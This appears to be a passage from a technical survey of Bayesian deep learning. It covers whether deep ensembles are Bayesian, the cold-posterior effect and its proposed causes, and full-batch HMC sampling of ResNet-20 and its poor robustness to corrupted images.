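One SWAG run nearly matched five ordinary networks, though it averaged 30 draws at prediction time. The test images resembled the training data, and Fort and colleagues' account predicts that diversity helps less on such images than under distribution shift. Their account also explains why combining SWAG runs worked best. Separate starts find different minima, and each Gaussian covers the area around one of them. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) named this combination MultiSWAG in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, it had a clearly better NLL than a deep ensemble, even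 when both used many training runs.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right and includes others only because the data have not yet identified it. They argued that an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help even when no single setting is right.

Wilson and Izmailov rejected the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian model averaging. They argued that the members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a loss, so they should converge on one function as data accumulate, just as the posterior does. They also argued that the goal is to compute the posterior predictive integral accurately, which does not require samples from the posterior. With only five networks, good solutions that behave differently contribute more to the integral than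 draws from around one peak, which are largely redundant. On a toy regression problem, a deep ensemble came closer to an HMC reference than mean-field variational inference did, particularly between clusters of data. Mean-field inference is a weak baseline, however, since Foong and colleagues had shown that it is often overconfident in those gaps.

This argument justifies ensembles as a numerical approximation, but they weight the peaks incorrectly. Bayes' rule weights each peak by the total probability around it, whereas an ensemble weights it by how often training ends there. The ensemble also ignores the spread within each peak. Suppose a model has one parameter with a prior variance of 1, and one observation of that parameter has a noise variance of 1. The posterior variance is 0.5, but the loss has only one minimum, so every ensemble member reaches the same value and their variance is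 zero, however many there are.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, therefore added a force that pushes members apart. Each member $\theta_i$ follows

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\varepsilon\Bigg[\nabla\log p(\theta_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_jk(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\Bigg],\qquad k(\theta,\theta')=e^{-\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2/h}.$$

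The gradient of the log posterior moves each member towards a peak, as in ordinary training. The fraction estimates the gradient of the members' log density, so subtracting it moves each member away from crowded regions. The two terms cancel everywhere only when the members are distributed like the posterior.

This guarantee requires infinitely many members. If the posterior for one weight is a standard Gaussian and $h=1$, two members settle at about 0.52 and −0.52. Their variance is 0.27, whereas the posterior's is 1.

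Keeping the weights apart may also do little, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore developed a version that compares the networks' outputs on a batch of inputs. In their one-dimensional test, it came close to HMC, while plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were too confident between clusters of data. Wilson and Izmailov had found plain ensembles adequate in such gaps, so performance there evidently depends on the details of the problem. Later methods apply the repulsion to internal features or input gradients, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

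Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe training in both methods as a search over distributions $q(\theta)$. A plain ensemble minimises only the average loss under $q$, which is lowest when $q$ puts all its probability on the best minima. Adding the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior gives the variational objective, whose only minimum is the posterior if $q$ can be any distribution. This extra term adds weight decay and random noise to each member's training steps, which makes each member a Langevin sampler of the posterior. But these samplers can take an extremely long time to move between peaks of the posterior, so in practice the random starts still largely determine how many members end up at each peak.

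Another remedy keeps ordinary training but changes the weight decay. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Pearce and colleagues showed that an ensemble approximates the posterior if each member's weights decay towards a separate random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In the one-weight example, this gives a variance of 0.25, when the correct value is 0.5. Also adding independent noise to each member's target gives exactly 0.5.

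Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian is still disputed. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) links them to Bayesian inference with a prior fitted to the data. The answer makes little difference when ensembles are used to rank inputs by uncertainty. It matters more when someone relies on the size of the disagreement between ensemble members, because ordinary training does not ensure that it matches the spread required by Bayes' rule.

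### One larger network

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to distribution shift. Ovadia and colleagues had seen no improvement from doubling the number of filters, which seems to conflict with this result. But their wider networks were also no more accurate on corrupted images, so their test did not compare an ensemble with a single network of equal accuracy.

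If Abe and colleagues are right, much of the ensemble's advantage in 2019 came from better prediction, and diversity among its members was only one way to achieve that. The choice between an ensemble and a single larger network then depends partly on the computing resources available. Five networks can train in parallel without communicating, while a single larger one avoids storing and running several models. The balance may also change with scale, since Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, find that as language models grow, ensembles become more competitive with a single model of the same total size.

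## The cold-posterior puzzle, 2020 to 2026

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that sampling the posterior more accurately did not improve predictions, although it should if Bayes' rule is the right way to learn from data. They used a minibatch sampler on two networks. ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, classified CIFAR-10 images, and a CNN-LSTM, a text-reading network, judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive. In both cases, averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

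Raising the posterior to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ well below 1, improved the predictions. On CIFAR-10 the gains appeared below $T=0.1$ and lasted down to 0.0001, where the averaged predictions of 27 sampled networks beat those of the ordinary network. Calibration improved too. On IMDB the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

### What cooling does

The tempered posterior is

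$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=0.01$, every training example counts 100 times and the variance of a Gaussian prior shrinks to a hundredth of its original value. Cooling a Gaussian posterior leaves its mean unchanged and multiplies its variance by $T$. In the earlier one-weight model, cooling to $T=0.01$ reduces the posterior variance after ten examples from 0.09 to 0.0009. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability concentrates at the posterior's highest peaks.

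For a Bayesian, counting an example 100 times means using evidence that nobody collected. It also shouldn't improve predictions, because if the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, no method has a better expected log-likelihood than the posterior at $T=1$. A gain from cooling therefore means that the sampler, the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

Researchers had been using cold posteriors for years. The original code for the cyclical sampler described earlier had inadvertently used $T=1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.004. In variational inference, researchers had multiplied the KL term by factors between 1/2 and 0.00001, which has much the same effect. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

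### Was the sampler at fault?

Their sampler used friction and cyclical step sizes without an acceptance test, so they had to show that it was accurate. Under correct sampling, the momentum should have a known distribution, and each weight times its energy gradient should average $T$. They monitored both quantities, and the sampler passed both checks. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 on CIFAR-10 left the best temperature below 1.

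They also built a problem on which $T=1$ had to be best by generating data from small networks drawn from the prior, each with one to three layers of ten units. On these data their sampler and HMC agreed closely, and both predicted best at $T=1$. This test used full batches, so it did not cover errors from minibatch noise. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, used the same diagnostics and acknowledged that a sampler could pass them and still be inaccurate.

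Stronger evidence comes from Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. Ben Adlam and colleagues, as Noci and colleagues recount, found a cold-posterior effect there when the model assumed too much noise. If the assumed noise variance is 1 and the true value is 0.1, raising the likelihood to the power 10 corrects the mistake exactly. The effect therefore does not require inaccurate inference, though inaccurate inference can contribute to it, as the excess variance of mean-field approximations does.

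### Data augmentation

People usually train image classifiers on randomly altered copies of the training images, a practice called data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had flipped and cropped their images. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) left augmentation out and sampled with full-batch HMC. On IMDB they tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T=1$, where the Bayesian average also beat a deep ensemble. Only the ECE improved with cooling, and the improvement was slight.

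They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10, with and without augmentation. They also tried replacing batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which normalises each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
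| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helped when networks were trained with data augmentation and hurt when they were trained without it, whichever normalisation was used. But turning augmentation off is an unattractive way to remove the cold-posterior effect, because the best network trained without augmentation was four percentage points less accurate than the best one trained with it.

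Data augmentation can't explain the IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings, they got an accuracy of 85.5% and an NLL of 0.35 at $T=1$, compared with the 81% and 0.45 originally reported. The IMDB result may therefore have depended on the sampler's settings.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why augmentation has this effect. Suppose each image has $K$ altered versions $t_1(x),\dots,t_K(x)$ and the sampler picks one at random at every step. On average, its gradient is that of a posterior

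$$p_{\text{aug}}(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K}p\big(y_i\mid t_j(x_i),\theta\big)^{1/K}.$$

Each version counts as only $1/K$ of an example. If the network's outputs for the different versions are unrelated, this weakens the evidence about each output. For instance, a Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 predicts 0.91 at an input where it has observed a target of 1. With ten unrelated versions, the noise variance is effectively 1 and the prediction drops to 0.5.

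Setting $T=1/K$ would give each version full weight, which is right only if the versions are unrelated. If all $K$ were identical, $T=1$ would be correct. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expected more varied augmentation to need a lower temperature, and found this on CIFAR-10. With flips alone, which give two versions of each image, the best temperature was 1. With crops, which give about 100, it was between 0.01 and 0.1. With AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion, it was 0.0001 or less.

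Seth Nabarro and colleagues tried to repair the likelihood instead. They averaged the network's predictions over all augmented versions of an image before scoring the label. This gives a valid likelihood, but the cold-posterior effect remained. Kapoor and colleagues replied that a valid likelihood may still not describe how the labels arose, since the people who labelled CIFAR-10 did not look at every possible crop of each image. They derived a different augmentation likelihood, but it was much harder to sample and brought no significant benefit.

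### A likelihood that expects noisy labels

In regression, the designer can set the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The softmax likelihood used in classification has no such constant, so the same model serves for carefully checked labels and careless ones. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the consequence with 100 classes and one labelled image. If the prior over the class probabilities is flat, it is a Dirichlet distribution with a count of 1 for each class. Observing the label adds 1 to the correct class, and the expected probability of that class is its share of the total:

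$$\frac{1+1}{100+1}=\frac{2}{101}\approx2\%.$$

At $T=0.01$ the label counts 100 times, and the expected probability becomes

$$\frac{1+100}{100+100}=\frac{101}{200}=50.5\%.$$

A model that assigns a training label a probability of 2% treats it as almost pure noise, yet CIFAR's labels are mostly correct. The example exaggerates the problem, because a real network's prior is not flat and links its predictions for similar images. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the actual posterior may be more or less confident than the example suggests.

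In the same calculation, lowering the starting count of every class from 1 to 0.01 gives $1.01/2$, again 50.5%, without any cooling. Kapoor and colleagues applied this remedy to CIFAR-10 with augmentation, using a starting count of one millionth and a Gaussian approximation. Accuracy was then close to its best at $T=1$ and hardly changed with temperature, while the ordinary softmax likelihood needed $T=0.001$. When they corrupted some of the labels, the best temperature and the best starting count changed with the amount of corruption, as expected if both represent beliefs about label noise.

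### Did careful labelling cause it?

Laurence Aitchison had proposed in 2020 that cooling corrects for the way people assemble benchmark data sets. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose class $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)^S,$$

which is a likelihood with temperature $1/S$. If each person would choose "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with 0.2, five people agree on "cat" 33% of the time and on "dog" 0.03% of the time. Among accepted images of this kind, 99.9% have the label "cat". A model of the accepted labels should therefore be much more confident than a model of one person's choices.

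Noci and colleagues tested the theory with both real and artificial curation. People had curated both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but neither showed a cold-posterior effect without augmentation. The researchers then used copies of a trained network as artificial labellers and kept only the images on which all the copies agreed. The effect appeared when they curated both the training and test sets, but not when they curated the training set alone. Curation can thus make cooling useful, but it doesn't seem to explain the original finding.

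### Was the prior poor?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected their prior, which gave every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with variance 1. When they drew networks from it, a typical network assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images to the same few classes, which is implausible for a dataset with ten classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold-posterior effect, and in fully connected networks the effect grew with depth and width.

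Noci and colleagues varied the influence of the prior by changing the amount of data. The log-likelihood is a sum over examples, while the log prior enters only once, so the prior matters more in small data sets. They trained on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 SVHN images, without augmentation, and kept the number of gradient steps the same. Cooling helped more as the subsets shrank. Aitchison's theory does not predict this, because random subsets of a data set have all been through the same curation.

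They found the same pattern with two overlapping clusters of points, for which the best possible boundary is a straight line. With 32 points, the posterior gave a more complicated boundary at $T=1$ than at $T=0.01$. The prior included networks with the best boundary, but apparently gave too much weight to networks with wigglier ones.

Noci and colleagues had produced the effect separately with augmentation, artificial curation and small training sets. They concluded that it has no single cause and probably no simple fix. Kapoor and colleagues largely agreed, but argued that all three causes affect how much label noise the model assumes. This account fits augmentation and curation well, but is less convincing for small data sets, where the prior's bias toward complicated boundaries is at least as plausible an explanation.

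Changing the shape of the prior has had mixed results. According to Noci and colleagues, Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold-posterior effect and improved predictions in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, priors that correlated neighbouring weights improved predictions but did not reduce the effect. Kapoor and colleagues add that neither kind of prior removed the effect from convolutional networks trained with augmentation, and that cooling improved the accuracy of the fully connected networks by only about 0.25 percentage points.

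### Underfitting

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, identifies underfitting as the common factor in these causes. Zhang and colleagues proved that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold-posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less well than it could.

A simple identity shows why cooling acts on underfitting. If one raises only the likelihood to the power $\beta=1/T$, then

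$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_\beta\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]\ge0 ,$$

where both averages are over the tempered posterior. Cooling therefore always improves the sampled networks' average fit to the training data, or leaves it unchanged. Whether this also improves predictions on new data depends on whether the fit was too loose to begin with.

In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Martin Marek and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. At $T=1$, the posterior clearly fit the training data too loosely, with the sampled networks classifying only 88% of their training images correctly. Across the many posteriors Marek and colleagues compared, training accuracy almost perfectly predicted test accuracy.

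Underfitting may also matter when inputs change. Izmailov and colleagues added random noise to MNIST test digits and found that accuracy fell much faster for HMC at $T=1$ than for ordinary training. At one noise level, an ordinary network classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, while a single HMC sample managed about 20%. Averaging samples made up for their low individual accuracy on clean digits but not on noisy ones. Cooling to $T=0.001$ closed the gap. The researchers expected the same on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but did not test it.

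### Is a cold posterior still Bayesian?

Wenzel and colleagues objected that a cold likelihood is not a probability distribution. If two classes each have probability 0.5, raising both to the power 10 gives a total of 0.002 instead of 1. Zhang answers that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior. The algebra for one training image is short:

$$p(y\mid x,\theta)^{1/T}=\frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)^{1/T}}{Z(x,\theta)}\times Z(x,\theta),\qquad Z(x,\theta)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x,\theta)^{1/T}.$$

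The fraction sums to 1 over the classes, so it is a valid likelihood. The factor $Z$ does not depend on the observed label, so it can be treated as part of the prior. At $T=0.1$ with two classes, $Z$ is 0.90 for a network that assigns them probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.002 for one that assigns 0.5 to each. The new prior therefore strongly favours networks that are confident on the training images, whichever class they predict.

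This justifies the distribution over weights but only partly justifies the predictions. Bayesian predictions under the new model would average the sharpened probabilities, whereas people who use cold posteriors average the original ones.

### Replacing cooling with a confident prior

Marek and colleagues asked whether one could choose such a prior explicitly and leave $T$ at 1. Using a wider Gaussian prior on the weights was not enough. It made networks drawn from the prior more confident, but after training, the posterior's confidence still depended almost entirely on temperature.

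A Dirichlet prior on the predicted probabilities, with a count $\alpha$ below 1, does favour confidence on the training images. But its density grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, and a network can push a probability towards zero forever by increasing one output. The posterior then has infinite total mass, so nobody can sample it. Kapoor and colleagues' Gaussian approximation had avoided this problem, but Marek and colleagues showed that it changed the likelihood as well as the prior, and neither change alone matched a cold posterior. They instead stopped the density from growing once a log-probability fell below a limit $v$, such as −10 or −50:

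$$\log p(\hat y)=(\alpha-1)\sum_k\max(\log\hat y_k,\,v)+\text{constant}.$$

With this "DirClip" prior, training accuracy rose from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior, so a Bayesian neural network can reach high accuracy with data augmentation at $T=1$.

In other respects the prior was a poor substitute. When the sampler started from random weights and $\alpha$ was below 0.8, accuracy collapsed to 10%, the rate of random guessing. The prior favours confidence in any class, so it reinforced early wrong guesses. Marek and colleagues therefore had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly. The prior also favours tiny probabilities more than confidence itself. With three classes and $\alpha=0.01$, its density at an almost even split between two classes is about 300 times its density at a prediction of 99%,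 because the third class's probability is so small. As a result, some networks gave correct test labels a log-probability of −50. Averaging over samples fixed this, but it took about 200 samples to reach the test likelihood that a cold posterior reached with about 20.

Marek and colleagues also tried multiplying the likelihood by the largest predicted probability raised to the power $1/T-1$. For a correctly classified image, the product equals the cold likelihood. Suppose there are two classes and $T=0.1$. If the correct class has probability 0.9, the product is $0.9^{10}=0.35$. If it has probability 0.1, the product is $0.9^9\times0.1=0.04$, which is a local peak. At an even split, the product is only 0.001. A gradient-based sampler must cross this valley to correct each image it initially misclassifies. The cold likelihood has no second peak, so it is far easier to sample, and they still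 recommend it in practice.

### A bound that leaves the temperature free

Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, question the assumption that $T=1$ should predict best. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a randomly drawn network on new data. For any distribution $q$ over weights, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{test loss}]\le\mathbb{E}_q[\text{training loss}]+\frac{T}{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)+\log\tfrac1\delta+\Psi_T\Big].$$

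Here $p$ is the prior, the loss is the negative log-likelihood per example, and $\Psi_T$ depends on how much training and test losses differ for networks drawn from the prior. At $T=1$, the $q$ that minimises the right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior. Lowering $T$ reduces the penalty for departing from the prior but increases $T\Psi_T$, so the best temperature depends on the problem.

They computed the bound for Laplace approximations that give every weight the same variance, on three regression data sets and MNIST. The bound closely followed the test NLL as the temperature changed. But it contains $\Psi_T$, which depends on the unknown data distribution, so users can't use it to choose a temperature. It also bounds the average loss of individual networks, which ignores the benefit of averaging predictions that differ. The analysis helps explain why $T=1$ has no special guarantee with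 limited data, but it is less useful for explaining any particular cold posterior.

### Reinforcement learning

Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, also found a cold-posterior effect without data augmentation in deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action. A colder posterior would seem to hurt an agent that explores by sampling from it, like the mushroom-eating agent described earlier, because too narrow a posterior could make the agent stop trying good actions. On simplified Atari games, with 50 runs per setting, colder posteriors scored higher, even on the game for which they had tuned the other settings at $T=1$. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of networks at peaks of the posterior also did better than posterior samples.

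They found problems with both the likelihood and the prior. Q-learning compares an estimate with the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. Bayesian versions usually assume that the difference is Gaussian, but it often failed statistical tests of that assumption. Trained weights also had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were much closer to a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as $e^{-|\theta|/b}$. Laplace priors improved performance, and priors learned from other tasks improved it further. These improvements are more persuasive than the distribution of the trained weights, which is only indirect evidence about the right prior because it reflects the training method as well as the tasks.

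### What is settled

The original CIFAR-10 result no longer counts against Bayesian inference in general, because augmentation was enough to cause it, for reasons that are well understood. The HMC runs also show that large networks can predict well at $T=1$. No single explanation covers every case, since the effect appears with exact inference, on small subsets without augmentation, and in Q-learning. Nobody has yet found a likelihood for augmented data that is both convincing and easy to sample. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks (2026)* still cites the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods.

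The puzzle mainly undermines the idea that a standard Gaussian prior is principled because it is simple. People chose it for convenience, and its effects on a deep network's predictions were hard to foresee. DirClip is a valid prior, but researchers arrived at it by trying to reproduce a cold posterior already known to work. Choosing the temperature $T$ on validation data is no worse than choosing a noise variance that way, as long as one doesn't claim that Bayes' rule guarantees the resulting posterior spread. At very low temperatures, little of that spread remains around each peak, so sampling from several random starts is almost the same as training a deep ensemble.

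## Sampling the true posterior of modern networks, 2021

When a Bayesian neural network predicts badly, it is hard to tell whether the posterior or the approximation to it is at fault. Izmailov and colleagues tried to settle this for networks of practical size in the same study that tested posterior temperature. They ran full-batch HMC and kept the acceptance test, regardless of how much computation this took. They intended it as a reference for judging practical methods, not as a practical method itself.

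### Sixty million passes through the data

Their main network was a ResNet-20 that classified CIFAR-10 images, without data augmentation. They put 80 images on each of 512 Google tensor processing units, and so used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images. They also replaced the rectified linear units with a smooth alternative, because the sampler then rejected fewer trajectories.

They chose the length of each trajectory with a simple calculation. Suppose the posterior were the same as the prior, an independent Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ for each weight. Each weight would then swing back and forth with a period of $2\pi s$. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its random starting momentum, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, a quarter of a period takes

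$$\frac{\pi s}{2\varepsilon}=\frac{\pi\sqrt{0.2}}{2\times10^{-5}}\approx70{,}248\ \text{leapfrog steps.}$$

The real posterior differs from the prior, but for most weights its spread was similar to the prior's. In short trial runs, raising the step size to $10^{-4}$ cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%, which ruled out much larger steps.

Each sample took about an hour. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 samples. This took about 61 million passes through the training data. Training an ordinary network took 500 passes and training an ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000, so HMC used about 2,400 times as many passes as the ensemble.

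### Did the chains converge?

Izmailov and colleagues used a statistic called $\hat R$ to check whether the chains agreed. It compares the variance of the pooled samples from all the chains with the average variance within a chain, and is close to 1 when the chains sample the same distribution. With three chains, a value of 1.1 means the variance between the chains' averages is about 8% of the variance within a chain.

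About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 had an $\hat R$ below 1.1, as did 98% of those on IMDB. Most weights were also below this threshold, but some had a very large $\hat R$, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. Different weights can compute the same function, which makes this disagreement matter less. Even a single chain produced varied predictions, and for the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues inferred that regions of the posterior that represent quite different functions are connected, and that HMC can travel between them.

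In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on corrupted images, using the samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the clean test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Chance alone could not explain the disagreement, because random resamples of one chain agreed with each other on more than 94% of images in every test. Each chain had therefore missed part of the posterior predictive. The samples are a good reference for familiar images, but less certain for unfamiliar ones.

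### Predictions on familiar images

HMC had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than every other method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, including ensembles of 50 networks. Its ECE was about the same as that of the other averaging methods. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions. "Agreement" is the share of images on which a method predicted the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, it compares one chain with the other two.

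| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical sampling with momentum | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

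Ensembles came closer to HMC than mean-field inference did, and the cyclical sampler came closer still. Although people usually call mean-field inference Bayesian but not ensembles, the ensembles' closer match to HMC supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that ensembles approximate the posterior predictive.

HMC's lead is less impressive because the ResNet-20 described earlier reached a higher accuracy with far less computation, using data augmentation and a cold posterior.

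The choice of prior made little difference on test data similar to the training data. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Widening the Gaussian also did little harm, possibly because a wide prior makes individual networks overconfident in different predictions, and averaging them cancels much of the overconfidence. For some test images, successive samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and then near 0. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the architecture matters more than the prior over weights.

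### Detecting unfamiliar images

They also tested whether the CIFAR-10 network could tell when an image came from a different dataset, using the confidence of the averaged prediction as the score. They compared HMC with two specialised detectors that work on an ordinary trained network. ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax temperature to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The table gives the AUROC.

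| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

CIFAR-100 is the harder test because its photographs are much like the training images, and HMC nearly matched the best detector there. HMC fell further behind on house numbers, although these should be easy to tell apart from animals and vehicles. It ranked about 12% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 1% for the Mahalanobis detector. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, measured HMC again and got similar values, 0.851 on CIFAR-100 and 0.874 on house numbers. Their ensembles scored 0.830 and 0.788. HMC therefore kept its advantage over ensembles, but both methods scored well below the best detector on house numbers.

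### The failure on corrupted images

The most surprising result was that HMC did worst on corrupted images of all the methods Izmailov and colleagues tested, although on average it was almost level with a single ordinary network. At high corruption strengths the single network was clearly better. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC classified 44% correctly and the single network 69%, even though HMC was more than five points ahead on clean images. HMC's log-likelihood at the highest strength was also slightly worse on average than the single network's. Wang and Aitchison confirmed from the same samples that HMC did worse than ensembles at every strength.

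*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to weights that the training data don't determine. The simplest case is a corner pixel $c$ that is black (zero) in every training image. Suppose a model's output is $x+wc$, where $x$ is a useful pixel whose weight the data have fixed at 1, and $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, $wc$ is always zero, so the likelihood is the same for every $w$ and the posterior over $w$ equals the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay finds the peak of the posterior, at $w=0$.

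Suppose a test image has $x = 1$ and noise has raised $c$ to 5. Ordinary training still gives an output of 1. The Bayesian output is $1+5w$, with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. In this linear model, the Bayesian average is as accurate as the ordinary prediction, and only the error bars have changed.

The average itself becomes wrong when the sum passes through a non-linear unit. A rectified linear unit outputs $\max(0,1+5w)$, which is 1 at the posterior's peak but averages 2.5 over the posterior, because the unit sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. Suppose a classifier adds two such units, each with its own $w$, and chooses class A if the total is below 2.5. When the corner pixel is black, the total is 2 and every sampled network chooses A. When the pixel is 5, 64% of the sampled networks choose B. A pixel value of 5 is extreme here, but 25 corner pixels with a value of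 1 have the same effect, because the variances of their contributions add.

The problem extends well beyond black corners. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, as in the earlier example of two weights. Any corruption that makes the pixels differ then adds a random contribution. More generally, if every training image satisfies a linear equation $\sum_i a_ix_i=a_0$, one combination of each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. The same holds for convolutional layers if all the small patches they process satisfy such an equation.

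To test this account, the researchers added noise to MNIST digits along selected directions. HMC and ordinary training were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. Along the 50 in which they varied least, HMC lost accuracy and ordinary training was hardly affected. The next table shows how fully connected networks performed on some standard corruptions.

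| Corruption | Ordinary network | Mean-field inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Drawing more samples did not improve HMC's accuracy on brightness, which was 23.7% with 10 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. Cooling the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

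Several approximate methods avoid the problem because they stay close to a peak. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained to different peaks, and MC dropout removes units from a network trained to a single peak. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, after weight decay has shrunk those that the data don't determine. Mean-field inference can reproduce the prior for the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image, but it can't fix the sum of two weights while leaving their difference free. Good results on corrupted images may therefore mean that a method approximates the posterior poorly, which complicates the many comparisons that use such images to rank Bayesian methods.

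Small training sets leave more directions undetermined, so they should cause similar problems even without corruption. When trained on 50 MNIST digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and ordinary training reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

### Repairing the prior

In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer that they called EmpCov, for empirical covariance. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights into each hidden unit have the prior

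$$p(w)=\mathcal N\big(0,\ \kappa\,\Sigma_x+\epsilon I\big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior variance in any direction is $\kappa$ times the variance of the inputs in that direction, plus $\epsilon$. For the black corner pixel only $\epsilon$ remains. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a pixel value of 5 typically changes the sum by about 0.05, not by 5. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of image patches. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels.

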